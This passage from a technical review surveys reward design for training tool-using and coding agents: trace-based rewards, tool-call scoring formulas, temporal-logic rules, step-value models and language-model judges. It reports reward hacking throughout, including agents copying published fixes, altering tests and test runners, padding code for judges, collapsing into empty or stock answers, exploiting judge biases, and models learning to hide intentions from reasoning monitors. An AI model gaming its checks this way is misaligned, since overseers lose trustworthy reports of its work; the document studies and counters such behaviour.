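The studies agree about how tests that reject correct work affect training, but disagree about how common such tests are. Liu and colleagues also compared tasks that passed their full audit with tasks that mostly hadn't, and the audited ones gave better results at every point they measured. But they found excessive strictness in only 17.6% of tasks, against Zhang and colleagues' 55%. Part of the difference comes from how they counted. Liu and colleagues counted separately the tasks whose tests checked something unrelated, and those whose issue they could repair by stating a missing requirement. Adding both brings their figure to about 29%. They also recorded only the first fault in each task, whereas Zhang and colleagues examined every condition in the new tests. Developers therefore need to know how a collection was audited to interpret its reported error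 rate.

Better tests still can't show how the agent arrived at its patch, and a copied reference fix passes any fair test of the finished code. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one model had copied the reference fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved.

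## Rewards computed from the execution trace

A program that reads the execution trace can base the reward on what the agent did as well as on the result. For example, the trace can show that an agent copied its fix, which a test of the finished code can't, because the trace includes the command that fetched the fix.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, record four items for each step an agent takes: the tool's name, the arguments, the result the tool returned and the step's position in the sequence. They also keep totals, such as the number of calls and tokens. For the refund agent, step 4 could be a call to the refund tool with order 1182 and $60 as arguments and "payment accepted" as the result. For coding agents, *The Verification Horizon* describes a log of commands, network accesses, operations on the version history, files opened or edited, and the final patch. The software that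 runs the tools writes this record, so a failed payment still appears as failed even if the agent claims in its final message that it succeeded.

The reward can be any function of the execution trace. *ToolBrain* (2025), a training framework for agents, accepts any Python function as the reward, and its examples include a check that the agent searched first and a penalty for long traces.

A developer could also reward the reasoning that the model writes between its tool calls. In *AWPO*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model score this reasoning and added that score to one for the tool calls. Simply adding the two brought little improvement, which they attribute to conflicts between the scores, so they adjusted the weight of the reasoning score from group to group. Rewarding reasoning also carries a risk. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting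 Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that penalising a model for bad intentions in its reasoning can teach it to conceal them.

### Scoring tool calls

If the designer knows which tool call the agent should make, a program can compare the agent's actual call with the correct one. According to an overview in *MATCH* (2026), some methods reward only a fully correct call, while others give separate credit for the tool, the parameter names and their values. Some also become stricter as training proceeds or subtract points for unnecessary calls.

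Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, give separate credit. Their score for correctness is

correctness = 6 × (tools + parameters + values) / maximum − 3

The first term, *tools*, is the number of tools that appear in both the agent's calls and the reference calls, divided by the number that appear in either. The second term computes the same ratio for the parameter names in each reference call and the agent's matching call. The third gives one point for every parameter value that matches exactly. The three terms add up to at most 1, plus the number of reference calls, plus the number of their parameters. An output with the required parts in the right order earns one more point. The total reward ranges from −3 to 4.

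Suppose the reference is a single call that refunds $60 on order 1182. It has two parameters, so the maximum match score is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. An agent that refunds $90 on that order gets 1 for the tool, 1 for the parameter names and 1 for the order number, for a total of 3. Its correctness score is 6 × 3/4 − 3 = 1.5, and the point for format brings the reward to 2.5.

| The agent's calls | Tools | Parameters | Values | Reward |
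|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 on the right order | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| The same, plus a call to look up the order | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3.25 |
| $90 on the right order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| $90 on the wrong order | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No call | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

The $90 refund earns more than half of the maximum reward, although the shop would reject it. This does little harm when other attempts in the group get the amount right, because the $90 attempt falls below the group's average. If the other attempts make no call, training reinforces the $90 refund, which is at least closer to the right action than making no call. The formula also collects tool names in a set, so taken literally it gives all 4 points to an agent that issues the correct refund twice.

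Qian and colleagues trained small models on 4,000 examples, after splitting longer dialogues into single steps with a reference for each. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 42.0% to 58.4%. Imitating the same examples lowered its score to 36.5%. They also tried a reward that gave credit only if every call matched completely. This made little difference to one 3-billion-parameter model, which scored 51.4%, compared with 53.0% under separate credit, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 36.7%, compared with 46.2%. The smaller model still made ordinary calls about as well. Its main weakness was recognising when no available tool suited a request, which it did in 12% of cases, compared with 56% under separate credit.

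An extra reward for longer written reasoning made the reasoning longer, but the smallest model's overall score fell from 46.2% to 33.2%.

A list of reference calls fixes one way of doing the task. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments*, instead divide each task into sub-questions and build a tool that can answer each of them. The tools run as local Python code, so a program can see from their output which sub-questions the agent has solved. In a turn with p calls that solve q sub-questions, the reward is

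2q / (p + 1)

Like the F1 measure, the formula balances precision against completeness. An agent that solves one sub-question with one call earns 1, but one that needs three calls earns 0.5. When the agent stops calling tools and answers, a correct answer earns 1/(t + 1), where t is the number of sub-questions still unsolved. A wrong answer earns 0.5 if the agent has solved every sub-question, which is more than the 1/3 it would earn for a correct answer with two sub-questions unsolved. This ranking makes sense if the correct answer was a guess, but not if the agent found a shorter route.

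Training with this reward raised the score of Qwen3-8B, used without its reasoning mode, from 23.5 to 49.5 on new tasks of the same kind. Its score on τ-bench, an independent test of customer-service agents, rose from 10.1 to 23.4. An older 7-billion-parameter model improved almost as much on the new tasks, but its τ-bench score rose only from 5.9 to 6.9.

The rewards that Vissa and colleagues wrote for their imitation of Jira and Confluence also credit good habits. In a task that requires both a ticket and a wiki page, each of nine correct fields adds 0.10. Reading before writing, checking the result afterwards and completing both parts together add another 0.45. The program subtracts 0.25 for a missing ticket or page, 0.15 for a duplicate and 0.05 for each call beyond the sixth. It then caps the total at 1.

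This last step can cancel a penalty. A flawless attempt earns 1.35 points in six calls. If the agent then creates the same ticket again, it loses 0.15 for the duplicate and 0.05 for the seventh call, which leaves 1.15. Both totals become a reward of 1, so training can't discourage the duplicate in attempts that are otherwise perfect.

### Rules about the order of steps

Comparing calls one by one doesn't show whether the agent read the returns policy before or after it paid. Elkoussy and Perez write rules about order in a form of *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. One of their rules is

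G(search → F cite)

G means "always" and F means "eventually", so every search must sooner or later lead to a citation. Other rules limit the number of calls, forbid a tool or require the agent to write back every file it has read. Each rule has a weight, and the program computes

compliance = 1 − (weight of broken rules / weight of all rules)

Suppose the shop requires the agent to look up the order before paying (weight 2), to read the returns policy before paying (weight 2) and to pay only once (weight 1). An agent that fails only to read the policy has a compliance of 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

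In Elkoussy and Perez's own tasks, an early arithmetic error makes the arguments of all later calls wrong. They therefore gave exact arguments little weight, and rules on the order and number of calls carry about 73% of the total. For training, they combined compliance with two other scores:

reward = 0.5 × compliance + 0.25 × correctness + 0.25 × closeness

Correctness depends on the final answer. Closeness measures how similar the trace is to a reference trace. It equals exp(−d), where d is a weighted count of their differences. A call with the wrong arguments adds 0.5 to d, and a wrong, missing or extra call adds 1.

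Suppose two attempts both have a closeness of 0.8. (This number is only illustrative, since a single call with wrong arguments already lowers closeness to about 0.61.) The first attempt obeys every rule but gives the wrong answer, so its reward is 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.70. The second gives the right answer but breaks every rule, so its reward is 0 + 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45. Elkoussy and Perez also give 0.1 for correctness to a wrong answer in the right format, which raises the first reward to 0.725. If the two attempts are in the same group, the update favours the one with the wrong answer.

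But few correct attempts break every rule. At equal closeness, a correct attempt scores higher than the fully compliant wrong one once its compliance exceeds 0.55. Swapping the weights of compliance and correctness would make the correct attempt score higher even with no compliance, by 0.70 to 0.50. Neither choice suits every task. Elkoussy and Perez give the example of a clinical agent that skips a required check for contraindications, which they count as incorrect even if its recommendation is right. The shop might prefer to give correctness more weight, because an agent that follows every step but refunds $90 costs it $30, while a correct refund made without checking the policy costs it nothing that time.

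A 4-billion-parameter model was trained on 300 short tasks with artificial arithmetic tools. On a separate benchmark of 360 harder tasks, correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2% and average compliance from 0.56 to 0.78. The average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1, because the untrained model had repeated calls without making progress. On patterns of steps that weren't in the training tasks, correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2%. These gains are measured against the untrained model, so they include the effect of rewarding correct answers. A model trained on correctness alone would be the natural control.

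### Credit for single steps

Rules and references need someone to say in advance what a good step looks like, which is hard because a single action by an agent often isn't right or wrong in itself. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentPRM* that an agent that clicks the wrong button on a website can go back. Another agent may have to leave the page it needs in order to log in first. *AgentPRM* therefore defines a step's value as the probability that the agent will go on to complete the task.

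The direct way to estimate a step's value is to restart the agent from that step several times and see whether it succeeds. Xi and colleagues tested a common version with 16 continuations per step, in which a step gets the value 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. This standard is generous, because an agent with a one in ten chance of success from a given step will succeed at least once in 16 continuations about 81% of the time. The label therefore shows whether success is still possible but gives little information about how likely it is.

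Sampling continuations from every step also takes a lot of computation. For an attempt of 100 steps, 16 continuations per step make 1,600. If each is half as long as a full attempt on average, labelling one attempt takes as much computation as running 800. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls such sampling impractical for long tasks.

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) avoids restarts by averaging the later rewards of all ordinary attempts that took the same action in the same situation, then training a model to predict that average. The predictions become less reliable as the policy diverges from the version that made those attempts, so the method alternates between collecting new attempts and retraining.

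Xi and colleagues also use ordinary attempts, but their model learns from its own later predictions, a technique called *temporal-difference learning*. Suppose it predicts a 40% chance of success before the agent logs in and 70% afterwards. Training raises the earlier prediction towards the later one, and moves the final prediction towards the actual result. The model also learns to predict how much each step changes the chance of success.

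Labelling steps by restarts used 1.5 to 2.8 times as many tokens as this method and gave slightly worse results. Xi and colleagues mainly used the predicted values to choose among possible actions while the agent worked. On 100 tasks in a simulated online shop, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 76.0% when guided by the new method, 70.5% when guided by a model trained on restarts, and 57.0% when guided by a model that predicts only the final outcome. The evidence for training policies on the predicted values is weaker than the evidence for using them to choose actions, because it comes from two small simulated environments. In those, performance rose more steadily than with the other reward models.

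A developer who trains on step values can reward the agent for the change in value at each step, which works like potential-based shaping. If the developer rewarded the value itself, the agent would collect reward for spending many steps in a promising position without finishing.

Yao and colleagues save more by not finishing most of the work. They stop a coding agent after 40 turns and predict from the trace so far whether its patch would pass the hidden tests. A language model makes the prediction using a rubric for that task, which a stronger model wrote beforehand by comparing earlier attempts with known test results. The predictions are possible partly because these agents correct small mistakes but rarely abandon a wrong idea about the cause of a bug.

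A 9-billion-parameter model was trained on parts of SWE-bench Verified and tested on the rest. It solved 44.5% of the test tasks before training, 49.7% after training on complete attempts with test results, and 51.6% after training on the early predictions. Training on predictions used 52.7% fewer tokens than training on complete attempts, not counting those used to collect the earlier attempts and write the rubrics. Its 1.9-point lead is small, and the reported margins of error leave out variation between training runs, so the evidence is stronger for the token savings than for the improvement in tasks solved.

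The predictions weren't especially accurate. For pairs of attempts with different test results, they favoured the successful one 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yao and colleagues attribute the good result partly to the number of usable groups. Tests gave every attempt the same reward in 34.3% of groups, whereas the predictor made no distinction between attempts in only 9.9%. When the researchers instead trained on the first 40 turns of complete attempts, using the actual test results, the score was 49.8%. Training on a shorter part of each attempt therefore doesn't explain the gain.

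### How an agent passed the tests

A trace can also correct a reward that comes from tests. The Qwen team had already closed some obvious shortcuts in its coding tasks, by removing later changes from each project's version history and cutting off network access where the task didn't need it. *The Verification Horizon* then examined what a policy still did in this environment. An automated review of the traces looked for seven kinds of suspicious behaviour:

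| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | – | 60.0% |
| Searching the version history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Altering the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Altering the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Fitting the patch to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tailoring the patch to the grader | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Retrieving the published solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |

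Only attempts showing the last two behaviours had an above-average pass rate. The Qwen team concludes that its precautions reduced the advantage of the other five. This doesn't follow from the table, because agents may resort to shortcuts mostly on tasks they can't otherwise solve. If an agent altered the test program on tasks it would normally pass 20% of the time, and this doubled its chances, the pass rate in the table would still be only 40%. Retrieving the solution accounts for only about 5% of all passing attempts at this stage. But the policy chooses where to look for information, so the designers can't remove every such opportunity beforehand, and training will probably reinforce behaviour that raises the pass rate.

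The team therefore added a *behaviour monitor* to training. It compares each trace with a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original pull request or looking up the identifier of a later change. Each entry describes the evidence in the trace, the information the agent could obtain and the response. If a trace matches, the training program subtracts a penalty from the reward. During training, a language-model agent periodically reviews recent traces, especially those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and the team adds any new shortcut that recurs to the list.

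The report compares policies trained with and without the monitor on three benchmarks. A pass is *hacked* if the monitor flagged it as suspicious and *clean* otherwise. The last column is the sum of the two.

| Benchmark | Clean passes, without → with monitor | Hacked passes, without → with | All passes, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
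| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
| Average | 40.2% → 60.5% | 28.6% → 0.6% | 68.8% → 61.1% |

The monitor almost eliminated hacked passes and raised clean ones, but the total pass rate fell by almost eight points on average. A developer who looked only at test results would therefore have chosen the policy trained without the monitor. That policy's pass rate stayed high during training, but its clean passes declined sharply towards the end.

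The monitor that supplied the penalty was also used to classify passes as clean. A policy that learned a shortcut missing from the list would therefore avoid the penalty and raise its clean score. Even without new shortcuts, the 20-point rise in clean passes doesn't measure how much better the policy became at programming, because some attempts that looked up a fix would have succeeded anyway, and these become clean passes once the policy stops looking. Running both policies without access to published fixes would give a fairer comparison, as would having people inspect a sample of the clean passes.

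### Behaviour that trace rewards misjudge

There are usually several good ways to do a task, and a reference trace contains only one. When Elkoussy and Perez tested existing models on their benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94% of the tasks correctly but satisfied only 15% of the checks on the overall order of calls. They attribute many such violations to shortcuts, including making several calls at once when each should have waited for the previous result. But making two independent calls together saves time, and a rule derived from a one-at-a-time reference will still penalise it. The shop can avoid this by writing rules only for steps it truly requires, such as reading the policy before paying, but someone who knows the business then has to write and check those rules.

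A trace records an agent's actions but not its reasons, so a monitor can misjudge why the agent acted. For example, a coding agent might open a merged change on GitHub to learn how a library is meant to behave, and the trace entry would look the same as if the agent had opened it to copy the fix.

Rules also cover only the behaviour that someone anticipated. Elkoussy and Perez's rules don't address privacy, for example, so the refund agent could follow similar rules and still browse other customers' records. The Qwen team's regular reviews reduce this problem, but a new shortcut earns the full reward until the next review. Training makes the shortcut more common in the meantime, though this also makes it easier for the reviewer to find.

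An agent can also collect credit for steps without completing the task. Vissa and colleagues report that one of their rewards, for moving a ticket to a new status, gave 0.25 for every tool call up to a total of 1, with no penalty for needless or invented calls. One attempt made the same call nine times and received the full reward, and the untrained model already averaged 1.00. Ye and colleagues' method gives credit for solving a sub-question, which is harder to fake, but their agent can still earn all the credit and give the wrong answer.

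Some rules reward an agent for doing nothing. Elkoussy and Perez also tested a rule that every name, file path and number in an answer must appear in the output of some tool. A refusal contains none of these, so it satisfies the rule automatically. When they instructed models to answer only from evidence they had retrieved, more answers met the rule, but for the larger models most of the additional ones were refusals. Using the rule as part of a training reward would also push a policy toward refusing.

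Rewarding steps only when the final result is correct would prevent both problems, but it would also remove the credit from failed attempts, where the policy most needs to learn which steps were useful. Vissa and colleagues compromised in their other rewards. The agent gets the bonus for reading before it writes only if what it wrote is a usable ticket or page, though some fields may be wrong.

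## Language models as graders

Simple programs can't check everything that matters in an agent's work. The refund agent can pay the right amount and follow every required step but still send the customer a confusing explanation, and a web page can load without errors but have a broken animation. For software built from scratch, *The Verification Horizon* estimates that covering every feature and special case can take hundreds of tests per project, too many for people to write for each training task. Developers therefore often use a language model as the grader.

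Model graders differ in what they see and what they return:

| Form | What it sees | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge: a general model with grading instructions | The request and one or more attempts | A score or a choice |
| Trained verifier: a model that developers train to grade | A whole trajectory, or two possible tool calls | A probability of success, or a choice |
| Rubric judge | An attempt and a list of criteria | A verdict on each criterion |
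| Interactive judge | A recording of the product in use, its code and a rubric | A score |
| Evaluator agent | A specification and a whole code base, which it can run | A checklist pass rate and an overall score |

The forms overlap, since a prompted judge often works from a rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the usual way to turn verdicts on a rubric into a reward. If s is 1 for a criterion that the judge considers met and 0 otherwise, and w is the criterion's weight, then

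reward = sum of w × s / sum of w

Suppose the shop's rubric asks whether a reply states the right amount (weight 3), explains the decision (weight 2) and is polite (weight 1). A polite reply that explains the decision but promises $90 instead of $60 should earn 3/6 = 0.5. If the judge misreads the invoice and marks the amount as correct, the reply earns 1. It also earns 1 if the shop forgot to include the amount in the rubric, and a better judge wouldn't change that score.

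### Judging web pages

The Qwen team's first judge for web pages was static. It scored each page against a checklist, using the page's source code and screenshots. The checklists for the 671 tasks averaged 25.9 items, of which 38% covered whether the page worked and 19% covered its content. The rest covered appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality.

The team tried two Qwen models, Qwen3.6-Max and Qwen3.7-Plus, as the judge. Both ranked eight models much as people did but often disagreed with people about which of two pages was better. Qwen3.6-Max came closer to the human ranking, but it agreed with people on 34% to 36% of single comparisons, against 40% to 41% for Qwen3.7-Plus. This is possible because each model's rank depends on its average over hundreds of pages, so many of the judge's errors cancel out.

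Stricter instructions lowered the scores and spread them out, but didn't change the rankings. The two judges also ranked the models almost identically. The Qwen team takes this as evidence of robustness, but the judges come from the same developer and may make the same mistakes.

A static judge also can't check a menu that opens only after a click, or whether a form rejects a bad entry. The team's interactive judge tests such features in three stages. A planning model receives the rubric and a structured description of the page, and writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A program carries out the actions in a real browser and records the screen. A judge model then scores frames from the recording, together with the source code, against the rubric. Planning all the actions at once takes less compute than letting an agent explore the page and keeps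 errors from building up, but the planner can't change the plan if a click does something unexpected.

The policy learned to pad its code for the static judges but not for the interactive one. The Qwen team attributes this difference to the interactive judge's reward, which comes from how the page behaves. This reduces the incentive to pad the code, but padding could still affect the score because the judge also reads the source.

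The team also used the interactive judge for *rejection sampling fine-tuning*, in which a model makes several attempts, a grader selects the best, and the model learns to imitate them. Choosing the best of four pages raised a model's score from 78 to 84 in a human evaluation. The team made no comparison with pages chosen by a static judge or at random, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the interactive judge.

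### An agent that inspects a code base

The Qwen team used a second agent to evaluate projects that a coding agent wrote from a description. The evaluator divided the description into a checklist of requirements, examined the code and reported the share of requirements met. It also gave an overall score, because some requirements matter more than others.

To test the evaluator, the researchers used 104 tasks from NL2Repo, a benchmark of such projects, with up to four attempts per task by different models. They treated each project's original test suite as the truth. *Best-of-N accuracy* is the share of tasks on which the evaluator gave its highest score to the attempt that did best on the tests. With four attempts, guessing would achieve about 25%. Kendall's τ measures how well the evaluator ordered all the attempts at a task, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The team revised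 the evaluator's instructions to correct faults it had observed:

| Version | Main change | Best-of-N accuracy | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run tests as well as reading the code | 57.9% | 0.379 |
| 2 | Test the whole program from start to finish | 63.9% | 0.420 |
| 3 | Don't repair the code, rely on its own tests or excuse its failures | 62.4% | 0.440 |
| 4 | Read only the parts of the code that matter | 67.4% | 0.473 |
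| 5 | Follow long lists of forbidden commands and procedures | 59.6% | 0.471 |

The third change dealt with an evaluator that sometimes fixed bugs before grading or dismissed a failed test as unimportant. The Qwen team concludes from the fifth version that too many rules overwhelm the model. That may be true, but τ hardly changed, and the fall in accuracy was only about eight tasks. In a separate comparison, what appears to be the same model scored only 62.6% with the fourth version, so scores can differ by several points between runs.

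Accuracy also depended on the model. With the fourth version, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 70.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 54.5%. Qwen 3.7 Plus averaged 67.3%, but its accuracy varied by about ten points either way between runs. Qwen was much better than DeepSeek at picking the best attempt, but the attempts it scored at 8 or more did slightly worse on the tests (0.595) than those DeepSeek scored at 8 or more (0.611).

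A developer who only wants to filter training data needs an evaluator that rarely accepts bad work, even if it rejects some good attempts. Reinforcement learning needs an evaluator that ranks all attempts correctly and gives them clearly different scores. If every attempt gets the same low score, the evaluator may be right about their flaws, but the policy can't learn anything from the scores.

The Qwen team has so far tested the evaluator only as a filter for training data. A model trained to imitate 9,139 attempts that the evaluator rated 8 or higher scored 23.5 on a set of project-writing tasks, while one trained on the same number of random attempts scored 21.6. Training for longer on all 19,050 available attempts raised the score to 24.8, so the filter saved training time but didn't produce the best model.

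### Scoring a coding attempt without tests

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a verifier to predict whether a coding agent's patch solves the issue, without running any code. The verifier reads the whole trajectory and answers YES or NO. Its score is

score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

where P is the probability it assigns to each answer. If it gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO 0.2, the score is 0.75. It learned from attempts labelled by tests, so it may also have learned some of the tests' mistakes.

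Reading the whole trajectory requires a model that accepts very long inputs. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the verifier could have scored only 12.5% of attempts, while a limit of 128,000 covered 99.5%. The final version accepts 256,000 tokens. When the verifier chose the best of 32 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified, the share of solved tasks rose from 51.6% to 62.0% for one coding model and from 67.0% to 74.6% for a stronger one.

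Choosing well isn't enough for training, though. Two early verifiers improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. As a training reward, the first produced steady progress, but with the second, training became unstable and collapsed. The invented scores below show how this can happen:

| Attempt | Correct? | First verifier | Second verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
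| B | Yes | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| C | No | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| D | No | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Both verifiers choose attempt A, so they are equally good at selection. Group-based training, however, uses each attempt's score minus the group's mean. The second verifier's mean is 0.625, so the correct attempt B gets −0.325 and the wrong attempt C gets +0.075.

AUC measures this difference. It is the probability that a random correct attempt scores higher than a random incorrect one. It is 1 for the first verifier in the table and 0.5, no better than chance, for the second. Shum and colleagues' two real verifiers differed by 0.095 in AUC. The first was also about three times better *calibrated*, which means that its scores were closer to the actual share of successes. With perfect calibration, nine in ten attempts that score 0.9 are correct. Because the two verifiers differed in both AUC and calibration, the comparison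 can't separate the effects of each.

For the main training experiment, Shum and colleagues added the verifier's score to a reward from the tests:

- 1 + score if the patch passes the tests
- −0.5 + score if the agent doesn't finish
- 0 + score otherwise

The verifier's score lies between 0 and 1, so a failed attempt can never receive a higher reward than a passing attempt. The score mainly separates attempts with the same test result, including in groups where every attempt fails and the tests alone would provide no training signal. But a wrong patch that passes the tests still receives a reward of at least 1.

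With this combined reward, the policy solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% when it trained on tests alone. It also scored 1.5 to 2.5 points higher on four other benchmarks, which makes chance a less likely explanation. When it trained on the verifier alone, the policy improved faster at first but finished with a lower score than with the combined reward. With a poorly calibrated verifier, it solved about half as many tasks on the other benchmarks as with the combined reward.

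### Comparing two tool calls

A program can score a tool call if it has the correct call to compare it with. In *One Model to Critique Them All*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) used such comparisons to train ToolRM, a family of judges that don't need the correct call. They collected calls by five models in the same situations and scored them by rule against the correct call. From these they built 30,000 pairs in which one call was better than the other. A judge reads the conversation and both calls, writes an evaluation and picks one. During training, its reward was 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one.

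Li and colleagues first trained a judge to score one call at a time. It learned to imitate the spread of scores in the training data instead of analysing the calls, and did poorly on new kinds of tasks. Comparing pairs reduced this problem, but judges can favour whichever answer comes first, so the researchers swapped the order in half of the training examples. In the test, a judge had to choose correctly in both orders.

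The best ToolRM judge, with 4 billion parameters, was right on 71.9% of the test pairs, up from 57.6% before training. The best prompted judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 64.2%. An ordinary reward model that gives each answer a numerical score did almost as well as ToolRM, at 71.2%, and beat it on tasks with several turns (61.2% against 52.1%). The test favours such models because a judge has to pick the right answer in both orders, while order can't affect numerical scores. Random guessing would therefore give a judge 25% and a scoring model 50%. Li and colleagues used ToolRM to select and correct tool calls, but didn't test it as a reward for training an agent.

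### Choosing an agent's steps with a rubric

Tests can't distinguish a coding agent that works efficiently from one that reaches the same fix after a string of avoidable errors. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, used a rubric judge to prefer better working habits. Their rubric has four parts, each with a weight of 0.25:

- following a sensible workflow, such as reproducing the bug and running tests
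- gaining useful information
- using earlier findings to plan the next step
- avoiding errors and loops

At each step, the agent proposes several actions. The judge receives the issue, the history of the attempt and the reference fix, and scores each action from 0 to 4 on each part of the rubric. The agent carries out the action with the highest total. In a version that uses less computation, the judge compares stretches of five or seven steps, including their results. In both versions, the researchers kept only attempts that passed the tests, then trained the model to imitate 500 of them.

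| How the 500 attempts were chosen | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| No further training | 28.0% |
| Tests only | 36.6% |
| Tests, and the judge chooses among 3 actions | 39.3% |
| Tests, and the judge chooses among 5 actions | 42.6% |
| Tests, and the judge chooses among 3 stretches of 7 steps | 40.2% |
| Tests, and the judge chooses among 3 stretches of 5 steps | 40.5% |

With five actions to choose from, the model also took fewer turns per attempt (32.0 on average, down from 35.2), and the share of attempts containing an avoidable error fell from 32.7% to 27.8%.

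A judge can help train a model that is better at programming than the judge is. In a second experiment, the model already solved 48.0% of the tasks before this training, while the judge could solve only 43%. Training with the judge's choices raised the model's score to 50.6%, whereas training on attempts selected only by tests lowered it to 46.8%. But the judge could see the reference fix, which makes a useful step much easier to recognise, so the result doesn't show that a weaker model can supervise a stronger one when no solution is known. The researchers used the rubric only to select examples for imitation and left reinforcement learning for later work.

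### How often judges accept bad work

Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, but Gupta and Joshi found that language-model judges more often err by accepting wrong ones. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. On rubrics for medical questions, a weak judge credited 10.3% of unmet criteria and rejected 6.8% of met ones. On science questions, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. One exception was a mathematics reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

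The effect of these rates depends on how often the policy succeeds. If a judge has the error rates measured on MATH-500 and half of all attempts are correct, about 29% of the attempts it accepts are wrong. If only a tenth of attempts are correct, as on a hard task early in training, that share rises to about 78%.

Using several models as judges helps less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one study in the survey, nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent judges.

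Some judges also accept answers that are empty or contain only a stock phrase, and larger judges are not reliably better at rejecting them. A policy can learn to produce such answers by trial and error. In one training run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of the policy's outputs became the same phrase. In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

Judges that reason before they answer were harder to fool in this way, but policies trained against them produced outputs that also fooled the stronger judge meant to measure true quality.

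### Rubrics as a training reward

A rubric divides one broad judgement into smaller questions, but the judge model can get any of them wrong. *Rubric Dropout* tracks these errors during training by having a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses. It then counts the criteria that the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge marks as unmet.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of three leading models for a similar comparison. As training progressed, the policy's own judge credited it with meeting more and more criteria. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, with a weak judge on medical questions, the share of these newly credited criteria that the panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. The judge's overall error rate before training would have been a poor predictor of this, because training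 favoured the kinds of answers the judge got wrong.

With a strong judge there was no such rise. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, but other judges who compared the answers without it preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. Like the shop's rubric that leaves out the refund amount, this rubric left out important ways an answer can be bad, so the policy could satisfy its criteria and still get worse overall. The judges without a rubric are also language models and may have biases too. Gupta and Joshi add that the experiment is one of several based on a single run or a single pairing of policy and judge.

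How people write the rubric therefore affects how well the trained policy performs. In another study in the survey, policies trained with rubrics scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, when the rubric writers had a reference answer and 32.0 when they didn't.

Language models used as judges often overrate flattery, long answers and answers that praise themselves. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave judges known biases to see whether policies would learn to exploit them during training. Policies exploited six of the eight biases, after between 68 and 478 training steps, and took longer to find those less closely connected with the task. A short trial run could therefore miss a bias that longer training would exploit.

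### A judge combined with a program

Developers often combine a judge with a programmatic check, and the two can work against each other. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from training a 4-billion-parameter model to write its own tools. Each tool consists of a Python function and a description of its name and inputs. A model that uses the tool sees only the description, so the function named there has to exist in the code.

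In an early version, a program checked that the description matched the code, and another model tried to answer test questions with the tool. A judge also scored the tool's quality, and half of that score counted towards the reward. If the named function was missing, the program gave 0 and ended the attempt, but the judge's rules only halved the judge's score. A useless tool with a judge score of 0.4 after halving would therefore still receive a reward of 0.2. In a group with an average reward of 0.1, training would make that tool more likely.

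The share of tools that failed the program's check fell from 34.9% at the first training step to 2.6% at the fifth, then jumped to 23.9% at the sixth and 28.6% at the seventh. The total reward had looked healthy until the jump. Tam and colleagues attribute the jump to the mismatch between the program and the judge, but they also write that the judge never saw tools that had failed the check, in which case those tools can't have received the 0.2.

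Their other explanation fits better. The judge gave higher scores to code divided into several helper functions, a style that had also correlated with good test results. The policy adopted this style and began to make mistakes about which function the description named. The model that tried out the tools had also changed after the fifth step, but tools that passed the check did almost as well on the test questions as before. Tam and colleagues report no run that changed only the judge, so the cause remains uncertain.

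Their remedies are useful either way. The judge now gives a score of 0 when the named function is missing, and its instructions include this rule with an example. They recommend counting the judge's score only if the work passes the program's check, and using the program for anything it can check exactly. They also advise tracking each kind of failure separately. An alarm triggered when more than 10% of tools failed the check would have revealed the problem at the sixth step.

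Tam and colleagues kept a judge in the final system. Removing the judge lowered the average score on new kinds of reasoning tasks from 78.3% to 67.8%. The score fell from 40.4% to 18.3% on questions about large tables but stayed at 42.6% on questions about images.

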